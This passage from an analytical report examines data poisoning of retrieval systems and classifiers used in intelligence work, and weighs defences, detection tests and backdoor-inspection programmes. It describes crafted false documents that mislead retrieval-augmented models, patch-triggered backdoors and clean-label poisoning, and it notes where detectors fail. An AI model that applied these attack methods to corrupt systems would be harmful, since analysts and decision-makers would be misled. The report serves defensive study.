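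The agentic design cuts the attacker's success with plain false documents by more than two-thirds, while adding less than five seconds per answer and losing no accuracy. It still fails on more than two questions in five when the false documents are crafted. In 63 percent of its wrong answers, it repeated the false document's language about outdated or incorrect sources, compared with 34 percent for the standard design. Searching again seems to help less when the false document already includes a reason to dismiss what the search will find.

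The recursive design resisted best and lost almost no ordinary accuracy, but took about twelve times as long as the standard one. It is not clear why it did so well. It may reason better about conflicts, or the false document may have less influence among 2,600 passages than among ten. Dilution probably doesn't fully explain the result, because the recursive design came across the plain false documents more often than the others did (in about 95 percent of cases, against 62) and still resisted most of them.

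The debate design resisted false documents but was less useful. Even with no false document in the store, it failed to commit to an answer 41 percent of the time. Korn had rebuilt the design from another team's work, with a different model and some changes, so the original might perform better.

The results also show that being convincing matters more than being found by the search. In the standard design, crafted documents beat plain ones by 50 percentage points over all the questions. Korn compared the two kinds on the questions where the search had found both, and attributed 32 of the 50 points to the crafted text being more convincing and the other 18 to the search finding it more often. In the agentic design, the corresponding figures were 30 and 4 points. Better search ranking alone would therefore leave most of the crafted documents' advantage intact.

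None of the designs warned the user often. After correcting for errors in the automatic grading, Korn estimated that under the crafted attack the standard design gave the right answer and pointed out the conflict in 3 to 4 percent of cases, and the debate design did so in 10 to 11 percent.

These results all come from one small model. Korn cites other research in which systems built on Claude resisted poisoning much better than others in the same set-up, so a stronger model might narrow the gaps. But the false documents were not tailored to any particular design, and attackers who knew the design could probably do better.

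### Filtering the retrieved texts

The simplest filters look for texts that seem odd. Zou and colleagues scored each text's perplexity, which tends to be higher for less fluent writing. This worked poorly because a language model had written the false texts fluently. A filter strict enough to catch most of them would also have discarded a large share of the genuine texts. Deleting exact duplicates had no effect. Rewording the question before searching lowered the attack's success rate from 97 to 87 percent. Retrieving 50 passages instead of 5 cut it from 99 to 41 percent on one set of questions, but an attacker can respond by planting more documents.

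Kim, Lee and Koo (2025), in *Rescuing the Unpoisoned*, detect false texts by their resemblance to one another. Texts written to support the same false answer tend to be unusually alike, so their filter, RAGDefender, groups the retrieved passages by similarity and removes the tightest group. When false texts outnumbered genuine ones four to one, it reduced the attack's success rate from 89 to 2 percent. It adds no calls to the language model and took under a second per question. Attackers who deliberately made their texts less alike succeeded only 15 percent of the time. RAGDefender did worse inside one of three existing retrieval systems, where the attack succeeded in 62 percent of cases on average.

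A lone false document could well get past this filter, because there are no other false documents for it to resemble. The main tests used at least as many false texts as genuine ones. If the filter assumes there is just one false passage, its formulas remove one of the two most similar passages, which may well be two genuine reports that agree. Intelligence archives also contain many legitimate near-copies. If six newspapers print the same agency story about the tanker, the filter may remove the story and keep the forgery.

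### Answering from separate groups

Another defence has the model answer from each passage, or each small group of passages, on its own, and then compares the answers. A false document can then corrupt only the group it is in. With g groups and m false documents, at most m groups are corrupted, so the truth keeps its majority whenever

m < g / 2

provided that all the clean groups find the right answer. With five passages in five groups, one false document loses by four to one, whereas in the standard design it won 48 percent of the time.

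In Kim and colleagues' tests, the attack still succeeded 69 percent of the time against RobustRAG, the best-known system of this kind. That result reflects the number of false documents more than the method, because false passages outnumbered genuine ones by four to one and a majority vote fails when most passages are false.

The condition about clean groups is harder to satisfy in intelligence work. If only one genuine report gives the tanker's position, a single false report ties the vote, however many groups there are. Some answers also need two documents, such as one that gives the ship's new name and another that gives the position of a ship with that name. A model that receives them separately may be unable to answer from either.

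In Korn's debate design, ten copies of the model read passages separately and could then read each other's arguments. The attack succeeded nearly half the time, even though nine of the copies read genuine passages. Separating the copies did remove the crafted document's extra persuasiveness, since it did no better than a plain one once the search had found it. The failure occurred in the step that combined the answers. Letting the copies read each other's arguments may have undone some of the benefit of separating them, though Korn did not test this.

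### Weighting by source

A system can also give more weight to sources with a good record. Suppose it gives a port authority's register a weight of 4, a newspaper 2 and an unknown website 0.5. Five unknown websites that put the tanker in port have a combined weight of 2.5, so the system still accepts the register's account. An attacker would need nine such websites to outweigh the register. If the system also counts all websites with the same owner as one source, nine websites with one owner will not be enough. That rule would help a good deal against a network like Pravda, whose many sites repeat each other.

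The weight has to come from a record of who supplied the document, not from what the document says about itself. Otherwise, documents made with the attack that Lu and colleagues describe, with its list of invented authorities, would get a high weight. An intruder who can write to the store may also be able to change that record, unless the agency protects it, for instance with digital signatures. Weighting also fails when a trusted source is deceived. Even when nobody is attacking, it can lead the system to discount correct information, since a fisherman's blog would get a low weight but may be the only source that correctly reports where the tanker was.

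Researchers have studied attacks on the document store much more than defences of it. In *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) sorted 135 studies by the stage at which each attack or defence acts. They counted 42 attacks and four defences that act mainly on the stored documents. They also counted 31 attacks aimed at questions the attacker cannot know in advance, and two defences against such attacks. They add that many filters rely on false texts standing out, while attackers have moved towards fluent texts that fit in with the rest of the store.

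### Laboratory questions and an agency's archive

Most of these experiments use questions with one short, verified answer, such as who wrote a certain film's theme music. An agency's archive differs from these test conditions in several ways, some of which would make poisoning easier and others harder.

In laboratory tests, the attacker knows the question almost word for word, but a foreign intelligence service would have to guess it unless it had stolen records of analysts' searches. The attacks have also worked when the question was reworded, which suggests that a good guess is enough. The attacker would still have to predict what analysts will ask about, such as a particular tanker in a particular week.

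The experiments also start with the false document already in the store. For a real attack, the formula needs another factor:

P(success) = P(admitted to the store) × P(retrieved) × P(model gives the false answer)

If an outsider has a 10 percent chance of getting a document into the archive, an attack that works 83 percent of the time once the document is there succeeds in about 8 percent of attempts. An intruder with write access is almost certain to get the document in, so the laboratory figures apply more directly.

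Other differences favour the attacker. Korn kept only questions for which the search found a passage with the correct answer, so the model always had a true passage to compare with the false one, whereas an archive may hold nothing true about an obscure port. The test questions are also mostly about well-known facts that were probably in the model's training data, which may sometimes have helped it reject a false passage. Training cannot supply a particular tanker's position last week. Finally, a document presented as news should be more plausible in an archive where the facts change daily than in a collection of encyclopedia articles.

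The type of question probably matters as well. Korn found that false documents tended to work against all four designs when the question had a very short answer, but were more likely to fail when the answer was longer and had several parts. Names, dates and places are therefore easier to falsify than an explanation of a government's behavior. Analysts need both, and the explanation usually depends on the names, dates and places.

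An agency's archive for one operation, with perhaps a few hundred reports, may be more like the small stores that Lu and colleagues used than like Wikipedia. Few other reports in it would compete with a false one to be retrieved. Someone on the team may also have read the whole archive, which gives some protection that isn't available with 2.7 million passages.

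## How corrupted output becomes a wrong assessment

A false answer on an analyst's screen does harm only when somebody relies on it. The answer usually goes into a report first, which other people read before a commander or official decides what to do. Each of them has a chance to notice the mistake, but in a case from the spring of 2026, nobody noticed it until military aircraft were in the air.

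### The Chinese ship

During the war with Iran, an intelligence report circulated in the US military that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. CNN revealed in September that the report was false (Lillis and Cohen, 2026, *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*).

An analyst at Special Operations Command had asked a chatbot about intelligence that the command's Pacific branch in Hawaii had supplied on the ship's cargo manifest. The chatbot combined public material with secret intercepts and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to format the finding as a standard intelligence report and sent it out, according to Ynetnews' *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship*. CNN could not establish whether the chatbot was a commercial or a government product. The difference may be small. Hindustan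 Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China* reported that a former senior official told CNN the government's tools are mostly copies of commercial ones.

The military prepared to intercept the ship. Four people described the episode to CNN, and two of them said that armed personnel were getting ready to board (Schuler, 2026, *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*). Officials did not look closely at the intelligence behind the report until then. When they did, they discovered the chatbot's mistake and called off the operation, and the ship continued on its voyage. CNN's sources called the report "entirely false" and said it "almost started a war". The ship's actual cargo is not public.

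Nobody has reported data poisoning in this case. The published accounts attribute the error to the chatbot, which apparently invented its conclusion. Gulf News' *3 US Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* reports that Senators Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons wrote only of a "potential" AI hallucination when they asked for inspectors general to investigate. FedScoop's *Trump's AI use to inform military operations questioned by House duo* reports that two House members later cited the near-boarding in a letter asking the White House for a briefing by November 11.

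### Which checks failed and which one worked

The analyst had the first chance to catch the error, by comparing the chatbot's conclusion with the intelligence on the manifest. The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* reports that the analyst missed it. How easy the error was to catch depends on who gathered the material, and the accounts differ on this. Most say the chatbot brought the public and secret material together, but The Indian Express' *How an AI chatbot's false nuclear warning almost triggered US-China war* says the analyst supplied both. An analyst who had chosen the material would have known roughly what was in it. If the chatbot searched government databases itself, the analyst may never have seen the passages behind the answer.

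Using AI a second time made the finding look better without adding any evidence. Commanders routinely rely on reports in the standard format, and they treated this one as accurate. The report probably didn't make clear how much of the work a chatbot had done, since officials found that out only later.

Someone may also have reviewed the report before it went out, but TechRadar's *'It almost started a war'* notes there is no information about which procedures applied. Officials told CNN the military and intelligence agencies have no single set of rules for verifying AI-generated information. Veteran intelligence officials added that AI increases the pressure on analysts to publish quickly. One source said similar errors had occurred elsewhere.

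Going back to the underlying intelligence was the check that worked. The Indian Express credits more experienced analysts with this, while other accounts mention only "officials". They had a strong reason to look again because boarding a Chinese ship could have led to a fight with China. A false line in a background paper would not have given anyone such a reason. Even a planned attack may not get an effective review. The senators also cited reports that an AI targeting platform had relied on outdated geographical data in a strike on Minab, in Iran. If those reports are right, no check caught the old data in time.

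A planted falsehood could follow the same path as the chatbot's invention, and might get further. Suppose a foreign intelligence service had put a false cargo record where the chatbot would find it. The chatbot would have repeated the record, the analyst would have turned the answer into a report, and the aircraft would have taken off. But officials who went back to the underlying intelligence would have found a document that supported the claim. To expose the planted record, they would have had to ask who supplied it or compare it with something the adversary could not have altered, such as their own photographs of the ship being loaded, and they had little time to do so.

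### Three reports and one source

Officials who doubt a document usually look for a second source that agrees with it. This works well if the two sources are independent. It fails with circular reporting, in which one claim arrives by several routes and looks like several confirmations.

Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 10 percent chance that a tanker transferred its oil at sea. In other words, the odds are 1 to 9. Three reports then come in, all saying that the transfer took place. Each report is four times as likely to appear if there was a transfer as if there wasn't. Statisticians call this number the likelihood ratio. If the three reports are independent, the analyst can multiply the odds by 4 for each of them:

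new odds = (1/9) × 4 × 4 × 4 = 64/9

Odds of 64 to 9 correspond to a probability of 64/73, or about 88 percent. But if all three reports repeat one honest source, they are a single piece of evidence, so the analyst should multiply by 4 only once, which gives odds of 4 to 9, or about 31 percent. If the source belongs to an adversary who would tell the same story whether or not it was true, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the reports should not change her mind.

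| Origin of the three reports | Combined likelihood ratio | Probability of a transfer |
|---|---|---|
| Three independent sources | 64 | 88% |
| One honest source, repeated | 4 | 31% |
| One adversary source that says the same either way | 1 | 10% |

If the adversary is twice as likely to plant the story when it is false as when it is true, the reports should lower the probability to about 5 percent.

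In practice the analyst can't be certain that the reports are independent, and even slight doubt makes a large difference. Suppose an honest source reports a transfer 40 percent of the time when there was one and 10 percent of the time when there was not. If there is just a 10 percent chance that all three reports come from one such source, the probability of a transfer drops from 88 to about 50 percent. When there was no transfer, three independent sources would all report one only once in a thousand times, but a single source would do so once in ten. So if the story is false, three matching reports most likely share a source.

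AI systems can make it harder to notice that several reports share a source. A language model that summarises a news story changes its wording, so the summary no longer looks like a copy, and the model may omit the story's source. A retrieval system that passes five passages to a model may not check whether four of them derive from the fifth.

The coverage of the Chinese ship is an innocent example of one source producing many reports. Ynetnews, Hindustan Times, Schuler and several others retold the story, and The Straits Times ran AFP's version as *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026). The senators cited public reports of it. All of these accounts trace back to Lillis and Cohen and their four anonymous sources, so reading six of them provides little more evidence than reading the original. The retellings also introduced a discrepancy over who gave the chatbot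 its material.

### Falsehoods that outlive their source

Copies of a falsehood can also remain after an agency has found the original. Suppose an intruder plants a record on Monday that puts the tanker in port. On Tuesday, an analyst's AI assistant uses it in a summary, which she files in the archive. A week later, another analyst asks about the tanker's owner, and his assistant finds the summary and repeats the claim in a new report. Security staff then find and delete the planted record, but the summary and the report stay in the archive. Because the assistants reworded the claim, searching for the deleted record's text may not find either one.

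Deleting the record might not even make the false answer less likely. In tests by Zou and colleagues, a model gave the false answer much more often when three of its five passages were false than when only one was. So if three AI-written reports have repeated a falsehood by the time somebody deletes the original, the system could be more likely to repeat it than it was at the start. The comparison is loose, because the researchers wrote their false passages to persuade a model. But a system that weights documents by source would probably favor the agency's own reports over the original, especially if the original came from an unknown website.

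How far the falsehood spreads depends on how many new reports each false one leads to. Call the average number r. If r is less than 1, the total number of false reports, starting from one, eventually reaches

1 + r + r² + r³ + ... = 1 / (1 − r)

That is 2 reports if r is 0.5, and 10 if r is 0.9. If r is 1 or more, the number keeps growing until somebody intervenes. There are no published measurements of r for any intelligence agency, but anything that makes reports quicker to write and old ones easier to find will tend to increase it. The AI assistants that the CIA plans to put into all its analytic platforms would do both.

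Doubts can also disappear from one summary to the next. The first might say that the tanker was "reportedly" in port according to one record, and the second might say that it was in port. An analyst who finds both could reasonably take the second as confirmation of the first.

The false report about the Chinese ship had already circulated across the military when officials called off the boarding. Stopping the operation did not require them to find every copy, and any copy left in an archive could still turn up when somebody asks a retrieval system about the ship or its owner.

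### How readily people follow wrong advice

Corrupted output would matter less if people regularly caught its errors. Researchers use the term "automation bias" for the tendency to rely too much on automated advice, and "algorithm aversion" for the tendency to reject it even when it is good. There is little experimental evidence on either in the armed forces. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) describes its study as the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population.

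In May 2025, 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point took an aircraft identification test. The researchers compared them with 702 people from the general public in nine countries who had taken the same test in 2022, all aged 25 or under with some university education. Participants had 7 or 10 seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. They then received advice, described as coming from either an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The advice was right or wrong at random. To measure automation bias, the researchers used only the easier rounds with AI advice, in which participants could check the aircraft's features against a guide.

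| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice rounds | 77% | 52% |
| Switched to the AI's wrong answer, as a share of all trials counted | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Estimated rate when the AI was wrong, adjusted for differences between the groups | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Did not switch when the AI was right, as a share of all trials counted | 44.4% | 45.1% |

Cadets therefore followed wrong advice less than half as often as the public did. These percentages may overstate people's resistance, because wrong advice could not mislead someone who had already given the same wrong answer. A rough correction assumes that the cadets' first answers were right as often as during practice. The AI was wrong in about half of their 516 trials, so its wrong advice would have contradicted a right answer about 200 times. The cadets followed it 20 times, or about one time in ten. The same calculation for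 the public gives about one in three. Time pressure probably made first answers worse than during practice, in which case the true rates were somewhat higher.

So the cadets seem to have correctly overruled the machine about nine times in ten. The public's weaker result is partly understandable, because 52 percent is about what guessing would produce, and people who are guessing have good reason to take advice. But the gap between the groups remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores.

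The figure in the last row of the table is hard to interpret. It seems to show that people reject good advice far more often than they accept bad advice, and Kahn and colleagues read it that way. But with 236 cadets, five easy rounds each and AI advice in four of nine conditions, there should have been about 524 trials with AI advice, which is close to the 516 counted. The count therefore probably includes many trials in which the AI agreed with the cadet, who then had no reason to switch. The researchers acknowledge that their measure cannot separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's first answer.

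The researchers' description of the adviser also affected the cadets. They changed their answers 8.5 percent of the time when told it had undergone extensive testing, and 4.6 percent when told it was still being tested. Whether it was an AI or a human made almost no difference. The public barely reacted to either description. Trusting a well-tested system more is normally sensible, but a system with a backdoor can pass extensive tests, and an honest description of those tests would then encourage people to trust it.

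Checking the system's output is harder for an analyst than for the cadets in this experiment, who could see the aircraft. An analyst who reads a summary of 40 documents often cannot check it without opening them. Kahn and colleagues also cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors when the automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. This finding is relevant to targeted poisoning because a system poisoned this way is accurate nearly all the time.

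Officials told CNN that younger analysts may trust AI too readily because they are used to it. The cadets, who were about 23 on average, are some evidence against this, since they knew more about AI and followed its mistakes less than the public sample did. But the experiment did not compare them with older officers. The public sample came from an earlier survey of 9,000 adults by Horowitz and Kahn, which suggests that a little knowledge of AI can be worse than none, because beginners tend to be overconfident. Many people who recently started using chatbots at work are presumably at that stage.

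### Four ways an assessment can fail

The Chinese ship was a false alarm, and false alarms at least attract attention. Poisoning can also damage assessments in less conspicuous ways.

**General loss of accuracy** mostly wastes analysts' time. Suppose a classifier examines 10,000 ships, of which 100 are military and the rest civilian. If it correctly labels 98 percent of each kind, it labels 296 ships as military, and about one in three is. If poisoning reduces its accuracy to 90 percent, it labels 1,080 ships as military, and only one in twelve is. The analysts then have more than three times as many ships to check and find fewer military ones among them. They will probably notice that something is wrong, so the usual result is a late assessment or none, though overworked staff may start approving labels without checking them.

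Poisoning that makes a classifier miss one kind of object or event is harder to notice because it produces no alert. Say an agency thinks there is a 30 percent chance that an enemy has moved missile launchers to a base. Its classifier normally detects such launchers 90 percent of the time. If the classifier finds nothing, the chance falls to 0.03/0.73, or about 4 percent, and the analyst can report with some confidence that the base has no launchers. But if somebody has poisoned the classifier so that it always misses that type of launcher, finding nothing is no evidence, and the chance is still 30 percent.

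If a corrupted system wrongly reports that a base is empty, nobody sends aircraft, so a last-minute review like the one that saved the Chinese ship from a boarding would probably never happen. Psychologists use the term "error of omission" for a failure to act because no alert came. The West Point experiment could not measure such errors, because participants could change their answers only after receiving advice.

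**A poisoned system can fail for the first time in a crisis**, after years of good service. If a system has answered 1,000 questions correctly in a row, one can be 95 percent confident that its error rate is below about 0.3 percent, but only on similar questions. The 1,000 questions would not have tested a backdoor whose trigger is a marking that a navy paints on its ships just before a war. By the time the marking appears, analysts have learned to rely on the system and commanders want assessments within minutes. Data drift in wartime could cause a similar failure, and the analysts would have little time to find out whether the cause was drift or poisoning.

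**Staff can also stop trusting a system that is sound.** After the November breach of the agencies' open-source system, an analyst could not have told from Volz and colleagues' report alone whether the intruders had altered anything. There are no reports that staff lost confidence in the system, but such a loss would have made it less useful even if the intruders had altered nothing.

Whether to abandon a suspect system depends on the alternative. Suppose an analyst working alone gets 80 percent of questions right, a sound system gets 95 percent right and a poisoned one 60 percent. Following the system produces more right answers than working alone if the chance that it is poisoned is below 43 percent (0.15/0.35). This calculation treats all errors as equally serious, but an adversary would choose the ones that matter most. It could be reasonable to keep using the system for routine work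 while refusing to base an attack on it. But units that have cut staff since adopting such systems may have few people left to do the work by hand.

Rejecting a system's correct output can also kill people. In 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that identification in favour of their own.

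## Detecting poisoned data and poisoned models

An agency can check a training set for poisoned data before training, or check a finished model for signs of poisoning. An agency that buys a model can usually do only the second, because it doesn't receive the training set.

### Screening the data

The simplest screening methods look for examples that stand out. As in a retrieval system, software turns each picture into a list of numbers, and it flags any picture whose numbers are far from those of all the others. It can also compare labels. If a picture is labelled "tanker" but eight of its ten nearest neighbours are labelled "warship", somebody should check it.

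These checks catch careless poisoning, but an attacker can get around them. If a bribed labeller relabels every picture of one class of frigate, each picture's nearest neighbours carry the same false label and nothing stands out. In a clean-label attack, the attacker slightly alters some pictures and leaves their labels correct. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes an early attack of this kind in which no single training picture looked suspicious. It also cites an attack on the human ratings that developers use to teach language models which answers people prefer. Poisoning 0.5 percent of the ratings was enough to cause harmful behaviour, and simple searches for outliers did not stop the attack.

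A determined attacker may also study the filter. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) describes a hypothetical scenario in which Chinese operatives break into an AI company, learn how its data filters work, and then fill public code repositories with poisoned code that passes them.

Reading a random sample works only if the training set is fairly small. If 250 of a million documents are poisoned and an agency reads 10,000 of them, the sample will contain two or three poisoned documents on average and has an 8 percent chance of containing none. If the same 250 documents are spread among ten billion, a sample of 10,000 has about a 1 in 4,000 chance of including any.

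### A test with a guarantee

Most screening methods offer no guarantee about how much poisoned data they miss. *Provably effective detection of effective data poisoning attacks* offers one for its Conformal Separability Test, which compares a suspect dataset with one known to be clean.

The developer trains one model on each dataset and gives both models the same picture. For every possible label, software calculates a plausibility score p between 0 and 1. This is roughly the share of reference examples that fit their own labels as badly as the picture fits this label, or worse. A label is acceptable to a model if p is above a threshold ε, such as 0.05. The test then takes the lower of the two models' scores for each label, and the highest of those:

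p(both) = max over all labels of min(p(clean), p(suspect))

If p(both) is no higher than ε, no label is acceptable to both models, and the test flags the picture.

For a picture of a warship with a painted symbol that acts as a trigger, the clean model might give "warship" a score of 0.60 and "tanker" 0.02, while the suspect model gives them 0.01 and 0.70. The lower of the two models' scores is 0.01 for "warship" and 0.02 for "tanker", so p(both) is 0.02 and the test flags the picture.

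If the two datasets were honest and independent, such complete disagreement would happen with a probability of at most 1 − (1 − ε)², or just under 10 percent when ε is 0.05. An effective attack always causes it, however much computing power the attacker has. This follows almost directly from the paper's definition of "effective", which requires the attacker's label to be unacceptable under the clean model and every other label to be unacceptable under the poisoned model. But an attack can fall short of this strict definition and still make the model produce a wrong label.

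The experiments used two standard collections, CIFAR-10 (small photographs of ten kinds of animals and vehicles) and GTSRB (traffic signs). The researchers put a small patch on some training pictures and changed their labels, then ran the test on new pictures with and without the patch. These are the results for a threshold of 0.05:

| Dataset | Share poisoned | Attack success rate | Poisoned pictures missed | Clean pictures flagged |
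|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.002% | 69% | 48% | 0.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.01% | 98% | 6.4% | 0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1% | 100% | 1.4% | 1.6% |
| GTSRB | 0.01% | 88% | 27.5% | 0.2% |
| GTSRB | 1% | 100% | 1.7% | 0% |

The test detects heavy poisoning very well but is much weaker against light poisoning. When 0.01 percent of the traffic signs were poisoned, the attack failed on 12 percent of poisoned pictures, and the test missed 27.5 percent of all poisoned pictures. So at least 15 of every 100 poisoned pictures probably fooled the model and went undetected.

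The researchers also tried a clean-label attack called Witches' Brew, which slightly changes about 1 percent of the training pictures so that the model misclassifies one chosen picture. The attack succeeded in 35 of 100 attempts. The test missed 9 percent of cases and wrongly flagged 3 percent of clean pictures.

The test requires a clean dataset from the same source, and nobody knows how large it must be. The order of the examples must also carry no information, a condition statisticians call exchangeability. Data drift violates this condition just as poisoning does, so a new satellite camera could set off the test. The test works only for models that choose from a fixed list of labels, which rules out a language model writing a summary. It is also applied to one picture at a time, so it can reveal a backdoor only when the trigger is in the picture.

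### Poisoned pictures of military vehicles

Almost all public research on poisoned images uses pictures of everyday objects. In *AutoDetect*, Liezenga, Wijnja and colleagues (2025) at the Dutch research organisation TNO tested both an attack and a detector on pictures of military vehicles. They collected 1,456 public pictures showing 2,438 vehicles, which they labelled as civilian cars, military trucks or military tanks.

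They fine-tuned two versions of YOLO, a widely used program for finding objects in pictures. To poison the training set, they blended a small colourful patch into the top left corner of some pictures and changed those pictures' labels to "military truck". The patches ranged from 10 to 50 pixels across, in pictures 320 pixels wide. The F1 score in the table measures accuracy on clean pictures, out of 100.

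| Share poisoned | Model | Attack success rate | F1 score on clean pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | YOLOv3 | Not applicable | 94 |
| None | YOLOv10 | Not applicable | 95 |
| 20% | YOLOv10 | 5–10% | 88–92 |
| 30% | YOLOv3 | 17–29% | 77–86 |
| 30% | YOLOv10 | 17–39% | 80–86 |
| 40% | YOLOv3 | 35–52% | 62–75 |
| 40% | YOLOv10 | 37–50% | 65–77 |

The attack worked poorly. It succeeded at most 10 percent of the time with a fifth of the pictures poisoned. With two-fifths poisoned, it reached 52 percent at best, but the model was then so inaccurate that ordinary testing would have exposed the problem. The models also labelled vehicles "military truck" about as often in clean pictures as in pictures with the patch, and sometimes more often. They may therefore have learned many wrong labels but little about the patch, which would make the attack closer to untargeted degradation than to a backdoor.

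These results are far more reassuring than the experiments in which 250 documents, or less than 1 percent of a set of video images, produced a reliable backdoor. Twenty percent of this small collection would be up to 290 pictures. The type of attack may explain the difference, since a patch in the corner of a picture has to change the label of a vehicle elsewhere in it. A symbol painted on the vehicle itself might work better. Liezenga and colleagues warn that clean-label attacks, which already work on simpler classifiers, would be much more dangerous if somebody adapted them to object-detection software.

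The AutoDetect detector uses an autoencoder, a model that compresses a picture and tries to rebuild it. The autoencoder was trained on ordinary photographs, so it rebuilds ordinary scenes well but strange patches badly. AutoDetect measures the average error in every 25-by-25-pixel square and flags the picture if the highest average is unusually high compared with those from a set of clean pictures. For the military collection, 99 clean pictures were enough, and a person could check that many by hand.

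AutoDetect scored an AUC of 0.941 on the military pictures and slightly higher on two large civilian collections. The AUC is the chance that a detector rates a random poisoned item as more suspicious than a random clean one, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. The best existing method that Liezenga and colleagues ran on the military pictures scored 0.902, and several methods designed to find defects in factory products did little better than guessing.

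Small patches are the detector's main weakness. On one of the civilian collections, its score fell to 0.527 for patches 15 pixels wide and 0.503 for patches 10 pixels wide. Liezenga and colleagues doubt that such small patches can do much harm, but with 30 percent of the pictures poisoned, the most successful patch was 15 pixels wide against YOLOv3 and 10 against YOLOv10. This may be chance, since the results varied a lot between patch sizes, but it gives defenders little reason to ignore small patches. Measuring the error in smaller squares helps somewhat if the defender has guessed the patch size correctly.

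Most of the pictures were taken from the ground, so they provide little evidence about satellite images. The researchers also added the patches digitally instead of photographing real ones, and they did not test whether removing the flagged pictures would have protected the model.

### Why most alarms are false

Half the pictures in AutoDetect's test were poisoned. In a real training set the share might be one in several thousand, so an alarm would be much more likely to be false.

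Suppose an agency screens a million documents, of which 250 are poisoned. Its detector catches 95 percent of the poisoned ones and wrongly flags 1 percent of the rest:

- poisoned documents flagged: 0.95 × 250 ≈ 238
- sound documents flagged: 0.01 × 999,750 ≈ 9,998

The detector flags about 10,200 documents, of which only about 2 percent are poisoned, and misses a dozen poisoned ones. Checking every flagged document would take about 850 hours at five minutes each.

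The agency could not tell from the number of flags whether it had been attacked. A million sound documents would produce about 10,000 flags, while this set produces about 10,200. The agency would have to know the detector's false-alarm rate to within about 0.02 percentage points to notice the difference.

Discarding every flagged document works much better than investigating them, and it can prevent attacks quite well even if the detector is nearly useless for proving them. The agency loses 1 percent of its data, and the dozen poisoned documents that remain are far fewer than the 100 that failed to plant a backdoor in the experiments by Souly and colleagues. An attacker who expected this filter would need to plant about 5,000 documents to get 250 past it.

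Discarding flagged data is risky for an intelligence agency because detectors flag whatever is unusual, which could include the first pictures of a new missile launcher as well as poisoned pictures. Filters on retrieved texts can also discard genuine reports, but the originals usually stay in the document store.

A second detector would help if it made different mistakes from the first. If it had the same error rates but its errors were independent, running it on the flagged documents would leave about 226 poisoned and 100 sound ones still flagged. In practice, two detectors that both look for unusual text will tend to flag the same sound documents.

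### Letting many models vote

A developer can also assume that some poison will get through and train in a way that limits its effect. In one such method, a fixed rule assigns each training item to exactly one of, say, 1,000 groups, and the developer trains a separate model on each group. Every model then classifies each new picture, and the most common label wins. One poisoned item can change at most one vote, as when a retrieval system answers from separate groups of passages.

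Suppose that without any poison, 700 of the models would label a ship "warship" and 300 would label it "tanker". Each vote that switches from "warship" to "tanker" cuts the lead of 400 by two, so the attacker needs to switch

(700 − 300) / 2 = 200 votes

to produce a tie, and one more to win. That takes about 200 poisoned items, each in a different group. The guarantee covers any kind of poison, including backdoors, and nobody has to detect anything.

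Splitting the training data lowers accuracy because each model learns from fewer examples. If a million pictures are divided among 1,000 models, each model learns from only 1,000. Accuracy falls most for rare categories. If the whole set has just 12 pictures of a certain frigate, at most 12 models can learn what it looks like, and the other 988 will outvote them. When Levine and Feizi tested the method in 2020, they could guarantee at least half of the classifications against more than 500 inserted pictures for handwritten digits, but against only nine for CIFAR-10, whose photographs are harder to classify.

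Training need not take much more computing than usual, because each item still goes to only one model. Using the system takes much more, because every new picture has to go through all 1,000 models. The method also suits labels better than prose, because a thousand differently worded summaries cannot simply be counted as votes.

An agency could put all of each contractor's pictures into the same group instead of splitting them at random. A bribed labeller at one contractor could then change only one vote, however many labels they falsified. This requires at least three contractors, and preferably many more.

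Another approach, differentially private training, trains a single model but limits how much any one example can change it. *Provably effective detection of effective data poisoning attacks* notes that this also reduces the effect of poison but currently makes models less accurate.

### Inspecting a finished model

In 2019 the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), part of ODNI, announced the TrojAI programme to find out whether a trojan, or backdoor, could be detected by examining only the finished model. Work began in 2020. NIST and its partners trained large numbers of models, some clean and some with trojans. In a series of rounds, research teams submitted detectors, which the evaluators ran on models the teams had not seen. The final report by Reese and colleagues describes two main approaches to detection.

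Weight analysis examines a model's parameters without running the model. Planting a trojan changes some of the parameters, which can leave statistical traces. Software summarises the parameters in each layer with figures such as their average, largest value and spread. A second, much simpler model then learns from many examples which combinations of figures are typical of trojaned models. This is fast, and in several rounds it took about ten minutes to check all the models. But it needs a reference set of similar models, both clean and trojaned, which an agency that has bought a single unusual model won't have. It also works less well on large models, where a trojan's effect can be spread over many parameters.

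Trigger inversion is an attempt to reconstruct the trigger. For a ship classifier, the software might start with a random patch, add it to pictures of many different ships, and adjust it step by step until the classifier labels as many of them as possible "friendly". A large enough patch will fool almost any classifier, but a very small one that works on nearly every ship suggests that the model has been poisoned. Trigger inversion takes far more computing than weight analysis, but it was arguably the most successful approach in the programme.

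The table gives AUC scores for some of the rounds. Where several teams reported trigger-inversion results, it shows the best.

| Task of the models | Weight analysis | Trigger inversion |
|---|---|---|
| Classifying images (February 2021) | Not reported | 0.93 |
| Finding objects in images (2023) | 0.75 | 0.93 |
| Answering questions about a text (2023) | 0.95 | Not reported |
| Moving through a simulated maze (July 2023) | 0.99 | 1.00 |
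| Detecting malicious Android apps (2023) | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Detecting hackers' network traffic (2024) | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| Large language models (2024) | Not reported | 1.00 |

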